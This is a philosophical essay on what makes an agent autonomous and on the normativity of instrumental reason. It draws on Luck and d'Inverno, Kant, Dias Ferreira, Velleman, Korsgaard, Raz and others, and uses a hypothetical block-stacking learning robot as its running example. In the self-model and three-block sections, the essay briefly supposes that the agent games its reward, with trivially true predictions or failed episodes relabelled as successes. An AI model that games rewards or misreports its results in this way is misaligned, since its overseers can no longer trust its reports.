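Computer scientists needed a definition for more practical reasons. By the mid-1990s they were calling all sorts of programs "agents", and many treated "agent" and "autonomous agent" as the same thing. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, tried to clear this up using Z, a notation based on set theory that engineers use to specify software. Leaving out the notation, their three definitions are:

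object = a set of possible actions + a set of attributes

agent = object + at least one goal

autonomous agent = agent + at least one motivation

Luck and d'Inverno define a goal as a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment, which the agent need not represent. A coffee cup on a shelf is an object, but once I fill it, it is my agent for storing coffee, and if I turn it over to hold down papers, it is my agent for that instead. In each case the cup satisfies a goal, but they don't suggest that it possesses one. Whether to call it an agent can depend on the observer. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of tea on a café table will leave it if he thinks it is storing somebody's tea, and clear it away if he thinks it serves no purpose.

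On these definitions, things become agents because some other agent has a use for them, which threatens a regress. In a bank robbery, for example, the getaway car is an agent because it serves the driver's goal of leaving quickly, and the driver has that goal because the robber gave it to him. If the robber got his goal from somebody else, and so on without end, the chain would never reach anyone who originated the goal.

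Luck and d'Inverno end the chain with motivation, by which they mean a desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate and adopt goals. Their example is a robber's greed. Greed isn't a goal, because it doesn't describe a state of the world, but it may produce one, such as having the contents of the safe in the boot of the car, if the robber's other motivations permit it. A strong enough fear of prison would prevent the goal from forming. The robber did not get his greed from another agent's plans, so the chain ends with him.

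Luck and d'Inverno describe a robot with three motivations, which they name achievement, hunger and self-preservation. In normal running, achievement generates goals of attaching tyres to cars on a production line. When the robot's power runs low, hunger replaces these with the goal of recharging. If it has worked so long that it may overheat, self-preservation generates the goal of pausing. Luck and d'Inverno call the robot autonomous because it generates these goals itself in response to its situation, and nobody imposes them on it.

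The weak point in this account is the robot's motivation of achievement. Motivations are supposed to differ from goals in not being describable as states of the environment, but tyres being on cars is such a state, and the factory's owners want it. If we call it a goal, the robot has adopted it from the factory and the regress continues, whereas calling it a motivation stops the regress at the robot. Luck and d'Inverno could reply that any tracing of goals has to stop somewhere, and that it is useful to stop where a system starts choosing for itself between fitting tyres and recharging. That rule is sensible for someone designing a factory, but it means that the designer's choice of label helps to decide whether the robot is autonomous.

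### Why Kant would call the result heteronomy

Greed ends the regress because it settles whose goal the robbery is. Kant asks what gives the robber's rule its authority, which greed does not explain. "Rob the bank, if you want more money" binds a man only while he wants more money. In 1785 Kant held that a will that takes its rule from a desire gets its law from nature, even when the desire is its own. The engineers therefore define an autonomous agent as one that takes its goals from its own desires, which Kant calls heteronomy.

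The robot's rules are also conditional. "Recharge, if you are to keep running" depends on a hunger that somebody built in. Adding motivations will not bring the robot closer to Kant's autonomy, because each new one only adds another condition on which its rules depend.

This change of meaning can be traced to *Autonomy*, a later chapter in which Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe translate the word from its Greek roots as "self law" or "self government". They reason that to govern oneself, one must be able to make one's own "rules (or in our terms, goals)". Having substituted goals for rules, they make the self-generation of goals the defining characteristic of autonomy. But a rule such as "pay your debts" governs how someone pursues whatever goals she has, and she can keep it for a lifetime while her goals change every week.

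Luck and colleagues distinguish autonomy from independence more carefully. Other researchers had measured an agent's autonomy by its share in making decisions, so that an agent acting alone has complete autonomy, one that votes with three others has less, and one that only takes commands has none. Designers can then adjust the amount, as an employer gives a new worker more freedom once she has learned the job. Luck and colleagues accept this measure as a practical approximation but deny that independence is the same as autonomy. An agent can generate its own goal and still need help to reach it. In their theory, an agent either can generate goals or cannot, whereas independence comes in degrees.

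### From motivations to learning progress

In 1995, Luck and d'Inverno admitted that they had not explained exactly how motivations generate goals. The design of autotelic agents specifies one way. The example agent is motivated by an interest in goals whose success rates are changing, and the sampling formula turns that interest into a probability for each kind of goal. Luck and colleagues describe motivations that vary in strength, such as hunger, which grows while an agent goes without food and falls when it eats. The example agent's preference for stacking is somewhat similar, because it weakens once practice no longer changes the agent's success rate.

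Under Luck and d'Inverno's 1995 definitions, the example agent is autonomous. The blocks in its tower are also agents, since each serves the goal of holding up the next. The glued block was an agent too if somebody fixed it there as an obstacle. They wanted to trace which things serve which goals, and for that purpose a block and a clerk can have the same role. But we can't learn much about self-government from a classification that works equally well for blocks.

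### Who can revoke the mandate

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, September 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, drops the condition about the origin of goals. It defines an agent as autonomous if no one holds an operative mandate over it. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on behalf of a principal, the person who created the record by an act of authorization and can revoke it. An agent with a mandate is "delegated". A thermostat's setting is a minimal mandate, although the thermostat is too simple to be an agent.

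Dias Ferreira separates three things that people confuse: the origin of an agent's goals, ownership of the agent, and authority over how it pursues its goals. He thinks only authority determines whether the agent is autonomous. It doesn't matter whether the goals came from the agent itself, its training or its makers, or whether an owner can switch the agent off. So a self-driving car is not autonomous when its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives.

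This sense is in some ways closer to the ancient one than the other engineers' definition is, since a Greek city could be autonomous whether or not it had devised its policies itself. The definition also helps identify who is responsible when an agent does damage. Dias Ferreira holds the principal who gave the mandate responsible, or the owner if there is no principal.

Dias Ferreira counts a system as an agent only if it has, at least in part, standing intent, perception, a way of appraising what is significant, constraints on its choices, and feedback. The arm may not meet these conditions, but suppose, generously, that it does. If the laboratory assigns it to practise on the staff's behalf, and they can cancel the assignment, the arm is delegated. Surprisingly, if they permanently give up that authority, the arm becomes autonomous that day, even though the sampler still draws stacking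 as the goal five times in six. Replacing the sampler with a technician who types in goals would change the classification only if the technician thereby acted as the arm's principal.

An agent that ignores its mandate also remains delegated for as long as the mandate stands. Dias Ferreira would count its behaviour as a violation of authority. Calling the agent delegated is right for assigning blame, but it doesn't show whether the agent will do as it is told.

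For Kant, whether a person has a principal does not determine whether their will is autonomous. A clerk may have an autonomous will even though his employer can withdraw his instructions at any moment, and a rich man who answers to nobody may lack one because he follows one craving after another.

### Statements about "autonomous AI"

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, distinguish several of these senses. Their example of a "self-driven" system is a laboratory in which an AI program forms hypotheses, designs experiments for a robotic platform and uses the results to form new hypotheses. It can run for a long time without human feedback, though people still prescribe what it does and how. Biologists use "autonomy" for an organism's self-regulation. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil prefer autonomy as authenticity, meaning that an agent's actions stem from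 what it has learned and experienced as an individual. They set aside Kant's self-governance because they think it requires consciousness, a claim for which they give little argument.

The following statements are all ones that somebody might make today, and each could be true while the others were false.

| Statement | Sense of "autonomous" | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| This car is autonomous. | It drives without moment-to-moment control. | The driver has to keep taking over. |
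| This laboratory is autonomous. | It adapts its own work for long periods without human feedback. | It stops after each experiment to wait for instructions. |
| This robot is autonomous because it decides when to recharge. | It generates goals from motivations, as Luck and d'Inverno require. | An operator sends it every goal. |
| This game-playing agent is autonomous because it answers to no one. | Nobody holds a revocable mandate over it, as Dias Ferreira requires. | Someone has authorised it to play on her behalf. |
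| This assistant is autonomous because its choices reflect its own history. | Its actions are authentic, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require. | What it has learned as an individual makes no difference to its choices. |
| This machine is autonomous because it binds itself by moral law. | Its will is a law to itself, as Kant requires. | It keeps the law only for the sake of something it wants. |

Even people who define "autonomous" find it hard to use the word consistently. Dias Ferreira reserves it for agents without a mandate, but then writes that delegation raises new problems as agency becomes "more capable, autonomous and persistent". A delegated agent can't become more autonomous in his sense without ceasing to be delegated. He has returned to the everyday sense, in which a more autonomous machine needs less supervision.

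Slips like this do more harm in an argument. Kant writes in the *Groundwork* that autonomy is the ground of the dignity of every rational nature. Someone might add that the example agent is autonomous, because it generates its own goals, and conclude that it has dignity. A technician who overwrites "stack" with "push" would then wrong it. Each premise is true in the sense its author intended, but the two use "autonomous" in different senses. If the word has Kant's sense throughout, the agent's goal sampler doesn't support the second premise. If it has the engineers' sense throughout, the first premise becomes the claim that whatever generates goals from motivations has dignity, which Kant never made and which would need its own argument. Reassuring conclusions need the same care. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim argue that truly autonomous machines would be ethical, but they use the word in a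 broadly Kantian sense, so their argument doesn't show that a robot that merely picks its own goals would be ethical.

Lacking this kind of autonomy does not rule out dignity either. If a company argued that its assistant could not possibly have dignity because the customer can revoke its mandate, the same argument would apply to the clerk.

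## Velleman from 1989 to 2009: acting in order to understand oneself

The motivations of Luck and d'Inverno's factory robot produce goals, and those goals move its arm. Many philosophers explain human action in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the standard theory, on which someone acts intentionally when her own mental states cause her movements. She wants something, believes a certain movement will get it, and so makes that movement. The American philosopher David Velleman thinks this explanation leaves out the person who acts.

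### The missing agent

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a small disagreement. He answers his friend's remarks more and more sharply, and they part in anger. He later realises that old grievances had produced a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had made him speak sharply. Desires and beliefs caused an intention, and the intention caused his words, as the standard theory requires. But he may still feel that he never decided anything, and that the resolve caused his words without his participation.

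Velleman wanted to solve this problem without adding a mysterious extra cause to the mind, so he looked for a mental state that does what we think an agent does. When a woman deliberates, we picture her standing apart from her competing motives, judging which gives her the better reason to act, and adding her own force to it. Frankfurt had assigned this role to higher-order desires, but she can stand apart from those too. Velleman proposed the motive that drives deliberation, a desire to act in accordance with reasons. She can step back from her anger and ask whether it is a good reason to shout. But if she steps back from the desire to act for reasons, she stops deliberating, because she no longer has a motive to ask such questions. Velleman therefore counts the force this desire adds to another motive as the agent's own.

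The argument shows that the agent can't deliberate without such a motive, but it is less clear that the motive is therefore the agent herself. A judge can't try a case without some wish to hear the evidence, but we wouldn't call that wish the judge. *Agency and Alienation* rejects Velleman's search for an agent "amid the workings of the mind". It recommends giving up the standard theory and looking instead at the agent's place in the world she inhabits. One advantage of Velleman's approach for anyone assessing a machine is that it specifies a function to look for.

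### What the motive aims at

A desire to act for reasons can't guide anyone who doesn't know what counts as a reason. *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (Velleman 1996) compares this to sending someone to hunt for something described only as "the quarry".

He had already proposed an answer in his first book, *Practical Reflection* (1989). It opens with a walker on Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't think why he is there, and stops. Velleman took this as a sign that people want to know what they are doing and understand why, and that this desire regulates the rest of their conduct. According to CSLI Publications' description of the book, he went on to develop accounts of intention, free will and the foundations of morals.

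In a 1996 essay, Velleman suggested that action, like belief, has a constitutive aim. He argued that people can entertain a proposition as a guess or a fantasy, but they believe it only if they, or their cognitive faculties, are trying to get the truth right. Truth is therefore the constitutive aim of belief, and evidence of truth is a reason to believe. He called the constitutive aim of action conscious control of one's behaviour, or autonomy. When he reprinted the essay in a book of the same title in 2000, he described reasons for an action as considerations that would make sense of it, as a scientist makes sense of an event by explaining it.

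*How We Get Along* (2009) begins with someone sobbing uncontrollably, who then gets hold of herself and settles down to have a good cry. In *Responses to Critics*, Velleman (2014) explains that her grief is the same, but she now sees what she is crying about and carries on partly because crying makes sense to her. If she had found nothing to cry about, her tears would have tapered off. The drive towards self-understanding is a second-order motive: it bears on how she acts on her other motives. It can reinforce her grief or oppose it, but it couldn't have made her cry by itself.

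Velleman compares such a person to an improvising actor playing herself. A reviewer of *How We Get Along* thought the analogy "rings false throughout", and Velleman concedes that theatre audiences take interests in a performance that people don't take in their own conduct, but his theory doesn't depend on the comparison. As evidence for the drive, he cites experiments in which people come to believe what researchers have induced them to say, or show emotions that researchers have led them to think they have. These experiments suggest that people feel a pull towards consistency, but they don't suggest that it operates in every action, which his theory requires.

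### Intention as an expectation that comes true

Suppose a child knocks a glass off the table and your hand shoots out to catch it before you know what is happening. Later an older child picks up the glass, calls "Here, catch!" and tosses it to you, and you catch it again. Both times your movement had the goal of saving the glass. Velleman counts only the second catch as a full-blooded action, because you consciously directed only that one.

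He explains this direction as a special kind of knowledge. We usually accept that something is true because it already is, as when we look out of the window and see rain. But we can also accept something in a way that makes it true, if it concerns our own behaviour. On Velleman's account, an intention is an expectation of this second kind. It works in steps:

1. You want to save the glass, and you see that you could do so by putting out your hand.
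2. You also want to know what you are doing as you do it, and this holds you back from moving until you have settled what you will do.
3. You accept that you will put out your hand to save the glass.
4. Moving your hand is now the way to do what you expect of yourself, so the desire that held you back now pushes you forward.
5. You move your hand, and what you accepted becomes true.

In the reflex, by contrast, your hand moved first and you found out afterwards. Expecting yourself to do something is not enough to make you do it, since you also need some other motive.

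On the standard theory, your desire to save the glass is your reason for catching it. Velleman agrees that the desire helps to move your hand, but he says it also does that when you catch the glass by reflex. He thinks your reason is your *recognition* that you want to save the glass, because it lets you understand the movement you are about to make.

### Neither one's own goals nor the Moral Law

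In Velleman's example, the older child sets the goal of the full-blooded action by deciding that there will be a catch, whereas nobody assigns you the goal of the reflex. If autonomy meant generating one's own goals, the reflex would count as more autonomous than the full-blooded action.

No one chooses the constitutive aim, either. Velleman says an end is something that an agent conceives as a possible object of her actions, so she must already be an agent to have one. The aim that makes her an agent must therefore be "subagential", something she can have before she is able to act. It doesn't specify what she should pursue. A nurse who spends her whole shift on tasks from a list can be autonomous in this sense, provided she does them with an understanding of what she is doing and out of that understanding.

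A theft can meet Velleman's standard of intelligibility. A clerk who takes money from the till to buy a coat may know exactly what he is doing and why, and the theft makes sense given what he wants. Velleman insists that people can act fully even when they think their ends are bad. He presents his theory as a version of Kant's strategy, with intelligibility in place of fitness to be a universal law, and calls this difference minor. Kant would consider it decisive, because the clerk's maxim is intelligible but unfit to be a universal law. Velleman also says, in what he admits are only somewhat Kantian terms, that an autonomous agent acts on her idea of a law, "the law of motivation". But this is a law about how desires move people, and Kant held that a will that takes its law from its desires is heteronomous.

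Velleman loosely connects intelligibility with morality. People who live together have to make sense to one another, so they develop shared ways of acting, and he thinks these tend to take the form of a morality. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes the result as "pro-moral pressures", which are weaker than moral requirements. Someone could still ask why she should care about being an agent in this sense, a question David Enoch raised in 2006 about all constitutivist theories.

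### A self-model for the example agent

Suppose the engineers give the example agent a self-model, a component that predicts what the agent will do and explains it from the agent's own records. The sampler proposes a goal, and the self-model writes a statement such as "I am going to stack, because my success at stacking is changing fastest." The arm stays still until the statement is in memory, and the policy then takes its goal from the statement. The engineers also add a drive, so that the program favours goals the self-model can explain and gets extra reward when the arm does what the statement predicted.

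The agent now seems to have a mechanical version of a self-fulfilling expectation. If a technician changed "stack" to "push" in the statement, the arm would push. The old goal code also controlled the arm, but the program never treated it as a claim about what would happen. When a block landed in the wrong place, the old program could relabel the attempt, whereas the new one can record that its statement was false and revise the self-model.

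It is harder to say whether the arm has a drive to understand itself. The arm never thinks about self-understanding, but that doesn't rule out the drive, since Velleman believes it works largely unconsciously in people. However, the arm could earn a reward for accurate statements without understanding anything, for example by saying "I am going to move" in every episode. The engineers would have to reward statements that explain something, and write a test for what counts as an explanation.

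The agent must also have motives that it can understand. Velleman grants that a robot can control its hand movements, but he thinks an autonomous agent also controls which motive a movement comes from, such as a wish to save a glass. The sampling formula favours stacking, but if that isn't a desire, the agent would be wrong to say "I want to get better at stacking." With an accurate self-model, it could say only that one number was larger than the others.

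The arm fails more clearly on deliberation. Velleman's drive has special standing because it keeps a person deliberating while she steps back from every other motive. The arm can compare three goals by how well it can explain them, but it can't evaluate whether learning progress is worth following. It can't step back from any of its standards, so we have no more reason to count the new drive as the agent than we had to count the old formula as the agent.

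These results don't depend on the goal sampler. If a technician typed in the proposals instead, the self-model would output "because the technician entered it". That would explain the arm's conduct just as well, and the agent would still meet the same conditions.

### Avatars, a Navy clerk and a cartoon dog

Velleman (2015), in the second edition of *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (first published in 2013), discusses software of roughly this kind. He starts with Second Life, an online world in which each user controls a human figure called an avatar. Users say "I ran" or "I bought a dress" when only the avatar did so. Velleman argues that although the running is fictional, the user literally performs it. A skilled tennis player hits the ball with her racket rather than trying to make the racket hit the ball. Similarly, a skilled user acts with the avatar, from her own beliefs, desires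 and intentions about the virtual world.

So acting only in a simulated world does not disqualify a program from being an agent. But on this argument, the action belongs to the mind that directs the avatar, and some avatars are directed by programs. Velleman notes that engineers call programs autonomous when the programs adopt and rank goals and make and revise plans. He says such programs tend to come across as clever machines with nobody home, and he calls them "rationally independent" instead, to leave open whether they are autonomous in the philosophical sense.

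Other engineers tried to make software seem like a person. A group at the University of Memphis built a system to do the work of a Navy "detailer", who negotiates with sailors about their next posting. They gave it a model of the emotions, which registered impatience when sailors wrote at the last minute. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University took advice from film animators. Two Disney artists recalled that the early Mickey Mouse would see trouble, look around for an answer and use it, but never seemed to think. They said a colleague later animated a dog that seemed alive because it looked into the camera and snorted.

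Mickey was the better planner, but Velleman explains the dog's effect on viewers by its apparent awareness of its own disdain and of an audience that would recognise it. He thinks people achieve the same effect by acting on a conception of themselves that others can interpret. The example supports his view that pursuing goals, however cleverly, isn't enough for agency. It doesn't supply a test for agency, because the dog was a drawing and wasn't aware of anything. A language model can easily write "I chose stacking because I was bored with pushing", and only tests of what causes the model's behaviour could show whether that is true.

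### Would such an agent be dull?

If people act so as to understand themselves, they might be expected to do whatever is most typical of them. The example agent shows how this could happen. Suppose its self-model expects stacking with a probability of 0.83, pushing with 0.10 and the glued block with 0.07, and the engineers crudely equate being intelligible with being expected. They multiply the chance of drawing each goal by the probability that the self-model gives it and rescale the results:

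new chance of stacking = 0.83² / (0.83² + 0.10² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.98

If the success rates stay the same, the self-model will soon predict stacking 98 per cent of the time. Using that figure in the next round makes stacking almost certain. The agent can then easily predict what it will do, because it has given up nearly everything else.

Velleman's reply to the philosopher Phil Clark, who had raised a different problem, contains an answer. Just as a sensible believer doesn't collect as many truths as she can, a sensible agent doesn't do as many intelligible things as she can. She does something only if it makes sense, but she also needs a motive for doing it. An action can also make sense without being predictable. A teacher who resigns after twenty years may surprise everyone, including herself, but if she has been bored for years, resigning makes more sense than staying.

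Velleman also allows people to believe things about themselves that aren't quite true yet. Someone who thinks of herself as brave may find the nerve to act bravely, and so become brave. He adds that such a belief can fail to make itself true, and he explains some weakness of will that way. His replies refute the objection that, on his theory, everyone should live by routine, but he still has to favour the familiar in one kind of case. If the teacher has equally strong motives for staying and leaving, but understands her motives for staying much better, his theory counts that as a reason to stay. It seems odd that she should stay because leaving would puzzle her.

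### The cyclist who may forget

Michael Bratman, an American philosopher best known for his work on planning, denies that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he describes someone who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows he is absent-minded, especially once he is on his bicycle. This person has no settled belief about whether he will stop, so he seems to intend to do something without believing that he will do it.

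Velleman partly replies in a footnote to his 1996 essay, though he doesn't mention Bratman or his cyclist there. He had earlier called an intention a self-fulfilling belief, and he now says he can do without the word "belief". He needs only the claim that a person who intends to act regards it as true that she will, in a way that makes it true. This answers critics who think a belief must respond to evidence, but it doesn't help much with the cyclist, who doesn't regard it as true that he will stop.

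Velleman could say that the cyclist intends only to try. He notes in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that "intention" can mean either a plan, in Bratman's sense, or what someone is aiming at. The example agent would need the same distinction, because its success rate for stacking is 0.50. If its self-model recorded "I am going to stack the blocks" before each attempt, half of those statements would be false, even though the agent was aiming to build a tower every time.

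## Korsgaard in 1997: why taking the means to a goal needs a norm for goals

When the example agent aims at a tower and the blocks fall, it has failed, but nobody would call it irrational. A woman who decides to get her driving licence, knows she has to book a test, and never books one fails in a different way. She seems to be at fault by her own standards. Most philosophers regard the principle she neglects, that one should take the means to one's ends, as the one uncontroversial part of practical reason. In her 1997 essay *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard asked where this principle gets its authority. She concluded that nobody is required to take the means to an end unless some ends are themselves required.

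### The hypothetical imperative

A hypothetical imperative, such as "Take the entrance exam, if you are going to law school", no longer applies to anyone who gives up the end. Kant states the general principle behind every such imperative in the *Groundwork*: whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. He thought this principle needed no special discussion because he considered it analytic, or true by virtue of the concepts involved. In his view, to will an end is to think of oneself as bringing it about, which already includes using means.

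If the principle were true by definition, however, nobody could break it, and it would make no sense as a command. The words about reason's influence are essential because they allow for people who will an end but irrationally neglect the means. The principle must also concern the means a person *believes* to be necessary, since it isn't irrational to neglect means one has never heard of.

Korsgaard (2024) points out in *How We Can Be Free* that the principle of taking the means to one's ends applies to every rational being, whatever she wants. It is therefore not hypothetical, unlike "You ought to exercise", which applies only to people who will to be healthy. Anyone who accepts the principle has already accepted one unconditional requirement, which is awkward for philosophers who think all requirements depend on desires.

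### The argument of 1997

Korsgaard's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A principle can guide someone only if she could violate it by her own lights.
2. Suppose that a person's end is simply whatever she is pursuing, or whatever she most wants when she acts.
3. If she knowingly passes up the means to something, it follows that this was not her end after all.
4. So she can never violate the principle of taking the means to her ends, and it merely describes what people do.
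5. For the principle to be a norm, willing an end must therefore commit her to it, in a way that she can fail to live up to.
6. She can commit herself to an end only if she takes there to be a reason to pursue it.
7. So there is a requirement to take the means only if there are also norms for ends.

In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) explains what it is to violate a principle by one's own lights by describing a woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka. Her drink will be horrible, but she has only misjudged the facts, and nothing is wrong with her will. If every failure to take the means to a goal were a mistake of this sort, "you ought to see a dentist" would be only a prediction that you would go if you understood what the visit would do for you.

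In an example from the 1997 essay, a woman resolves to overcome her fear of roller coasters, but at the last moment walks away in terror. If her end is whatever she most wants, then her end at that moment is to get away, and walking away achieves it. We can say that she has let herself down only if she is still bound to an end she has stopped pursuing. Korsgaard therefore writes that "willing an end just is committing yourself to realizing the end". Irrationality remains possible because a person can will an end, and so be committed to it, without keeping the commitment.

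### Hume and the dogmatic rationalists

Korsgaard directs the first half of this argument against philosophers who derive all practical requirements from desire. They often trace their view to David Hume, but she and several others read him as denying that practical reason exists. Hume held that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that intentions are neither true nor false. On this view, if a man takes the wrong road to Memphis because of a bad map, only his belief about the road is open to criticism.

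The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) recounts a counterexample from the British philosopher John Broome. A man's hotel is on fire. He intends to live and knows that his only escape is through the open window, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. None of his beliefs is false, so Hume would have to say either that this could not happen or that it is not irrational.

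Korsgaard's other opponents are "dogmatic rationalists", who say it is simply a truth about reason that one ought to take the means to one's ends. She objects that they cannot explain how this truth moves anyone to act. Suppose the woman without a driving licence accepts it but asks why she should apply it to booking her test. If a rationalist replies that she ought to apply such truths, she can ask why she should apply that one. Making "taking the means to my ends" one more of her ends wouldn't help either, since she doesn't take the means to the ends she already has. An engineer who added "take the means to your goals" to the example agent's list would face the same problem, because the sampler would only draw it occasionally, like any other goal.

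Realists can reply that someone who agrees she ought to do something but asks why she should hasn't understood the word "ought". This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain what understanding the word has to do with making the booking. Korsgaard's explanation is that the requirement comes from the woman's own will, because she gives herself a law by willing the end.

### Whether ends need norms too

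The step from commitment to norms for ends is larger. Korsgaard argues in her 2024 paper that a person has no reason to take the means to an end if she has no reason to will that end, however much she desires it. But if she has a duty to stay healthy, she has a reason to exercise even if she doesn't care about her health.

In *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) agrees with Korsgaard that people have a capacity for choice that goes beyond their beliefs and desires. But he objects that someone can have an end without seeing anything good in it. A man might decide to ring his former wife at midnight while thinking there is no reason to call. If he knows he must charge his phone first and doesn't, he is as incoherent as anyone else who doesn't take the necessary means to an end. This seems right, and it means people can commit themselves to an end without thinking they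 have a reason for it.

Thinking one has a reason is also different from having one. A man who thinks he has excellent reasons to avenge an insult may have none. Korsgaard needs real norms for ends, and in her later books she looked for their source in the identities under which people value themselves. The 1997 argument more securely establishes that an end must be able to bind a person who is not pursuing it at that moment.

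### A tower of three blocks

Suppose the designer gives the example agent a fourth kind of goal, a tower of three blocks. The sampler draws this goal, and for the whole episode the arm nudges blocks around the table without lifting any. An observer might say that the agent is incompetent, has some other goal, or is irrational.

The agent is incompetent if its gripper has jammed or its policy has never learned to lift. If it readily lifts blocks when the goal is a tower of two, it has the skill, but its policy doesn't yet use that skill when given the new goal code. More practice may fix that.

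The agent has some other goal if its movements serve a different target. A bug might be sending the policy the code for pushing, which the engineers could check by moving the marked spot and seeing whether the arm pushes the blocks to the new location. Or the camera system might register three blocks in a row as a tower, so that training has rewarded the arm for nudging blocks together and made it very good at doing so.

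To be irrational, the agent would have to stay committed to building the tower, believe that this requires lifting a block, and be able to lift one, yet not do so. Engineers could perhaps supply the belief by adding a planner that lists "lift the red block" among the necessary steps. The commitment is harder to supply. The code that represents a three-block tower stays in memory throughout, but it is only an input to a function, and the function returned nudges for that input.

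The reward function doesn't by itself commit the agent to building the tower. The agent would have got 1 for a tower and gets 0 for this episode, but it also gets 0 if the gripper jams or someone bumps the table. The reward is therefore the same whether the agent was unable to build the tower or could have built it and didn't try. The program may also relabel the episode as a successful attempt at whatever arrangement the blocks ended up in, and give the same nudges a reward of 1. People sometimes do this too, when they decide afterwards that they never really wanted the job, and anyone who could always do it sincerely would be unable to let herself down.

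A reward of 0 shows that the agent fell short of a standard, as does a clock that loses ten minutes a day, but the standard belongs to whoever wants towers or wants to know the time. A critic may answer that human guilt could also be a training signal, which evolution and parents installed because it changes what people do next. That may be true, and that origin wouldn't discredit the commitment. But a guilty person can usually tell "I couldn't" from "I didn't try", and blames herself only for not trying. If a machine accurately drew that distinction about its own conduct, the case for calling it irrational would be much stronger. A language-model agent can already write that it will build a tower and must first lift the red block, and then send only push commands. Whether what it wrote amounts to a commitment depends partly on how such statements affect its behaviour, which only experiments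 can show.

Stephen Finlay, in *Against All Reason?* (2009), thinks that even people are never irrational in this way. He accepts that it must be possible to violate a norm, and uses this against Korsgaard. He refines the principle to its most defensible version, that at any given time a person ought either to intend what she believes to be the necessary means or to stop intending the end. But he argues that intending an end just is intending to do what is necessary to bring it about, so nobody can violate this principle and it isn't a norm.

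Finlay considers a smoker who has resolved never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette. He says he can't imagine the man doing this while still intending never to smoke. Either the smoker has given up his resolution, perhaps for a new one that starts tomorrow, or he is deceiving himself about what he is doing. Similarly, the woman who flees the roller coaster is no longer resolved to ride it.

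These are plausible descriptions of people who give in to temptation or terror. Finlay's view is harder to believe of the man singing on the windowsill, because nothing tempts him to stay and he has no other plan. Finlay would have to say that the man no longer intends to live, and the only evidence for this is that he isn't moving. If Finlay is right, though, people differ less from the example agent than Korsgaard thinks, because the conduct of both would always be explained by their goals, abilities and knowledge.

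### Raz on whether having a goal gives a reason

Joseph Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees with Korsgaard that reasons for means depend on reasons for ends, but he denies that willing an end adds anything. He thinks reasons come from the value of what we might do. If someone has an undefeated reason to do something, she also has a reason to follow one of the available plans that would make it possible. Raz imagines a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career. She has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old even though feeding him is not one of her ends. But a would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to use poison by making someone's death his goal.

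Raz accepts that people who neglect the means to their ends are irrational, but he denies that this is a special kind of irrationality. The blog post *Instrumental Rationality* (2007) quotes his example of a teacher. If the teacher believes he ought to care how well he teaches but doesn't, he is weak in adopting ends. If he cares but never writes the comments on essays that he thinks essential, he shows the same weakness in taking means. According to Wallace's *Comment on Raz* (2005), Raz leaves room for virtues of agency, which are dispositions that generally help people achieve what they set out to do.

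So the sampler's drawing "stack three blocks" gives no one a reason to lift a block. If the laboratory needs the tower, there is a reason to build it, and that reason would be the same if the sampler had drawn pushing. The agent's failure to lift a block may still show that it is working badly. This reply is the easiest to apply to machines, because anything with a function can work badly. However, Raz means the working of rational capacities, which respond to reasons, and the arm may have no such capacities. The view also leaves out part of what we do when we tell a friend that she will never drive unless she books the test. We are urging her to change something, as well as pointing out that she isn't functioning well.

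### Broome's requirement and the agent that always gives up

If intending an end always required a person to intend the means, people could create terrible obligations for themselves. A politician who intends to stay in power, and believes he can do so only by killing his rival, would be under a requirement to intend the murder. Broome and others avoid this by giving the requirement a "wide scope", so that it covers the whole combination of attitudes:

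narrow scope: if you intend the end and believe the means necessary, you are required to intend the means

wide scope: you are required to (intend the means, or drop the end, or drop the belief)

The politician can then satisfy the requirement by giving up power. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* defends a deliberately weak version that doesn't require anyone to take means she doesn't know about, or to take a particular sufficient means when another is equally good.

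The wide-scope requirement doesn't depend on norms for ends, so if it is all that instrumental reason requires, Korsgaard's conclusion doesn't follow. Engineers could also easily build it into a machine. A monitor could check whether a goal is in memory, whether the planner lists lifting as necessary for it, and whether any lifting is scheduled. If lifting is necessary but not scheduled, the monitor could either schedule it or delete the goal.

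An agent that sets its own goals could always give up a goal instead of taking the means to it. It might draw "stack three blocks", delete that goal at the first difficulty, draw another, and keep repeating this. It would never be incoherent, even though it built nothing. The original example agent gives up goals more slowly. With four kinds of goal and no learning progress on three-block towers, the chance of drawing one falls to 0.2/4, or 0.05. But the sampler does this because the success rate isn't changing, and it would do the same to a goal that the arm achieved every time.

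Korsgaard wrote that someone whose timidity, idleness or depression always stops them from pursuing an end never really wills one. Such a person acts on one desire after another, and there is no agent apart from those desires. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that having an end is only a matter of coherence, but it doesn't show what is wrong with a single lapse. As the philosopher Niko Kolodny objected, someone who fails to book one driving test isn't in danger of ceasing to be an agent.

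### Kolodny's question, and Bratman's answer

Kolodny also doubts that we have any reason to be coherent as such. A reason to believe something is evidence that it is true, while a reason to intend something is usually some good that would come of it. A reason for coherence between beliefs and intentions would have to apply to both at once, and it is hard to see what it could be. He suggests that when we call someone irrational, we point out what she already thinks she has reason to do. The requirement to be coherent seems to have authority because her own judgment about her reasons has authority for her.

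The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Kolodny's suggestion with a woman who intends to kill her boss while knowing that she ought to give up that intention. If she now also intends to poison the office coffee, which she thinks is necessary for the killing, she goes further against her own judgment. Yet she seems to satisfy *some* requirement that she was violating before, and Kolodny's suggestion can't explain why.

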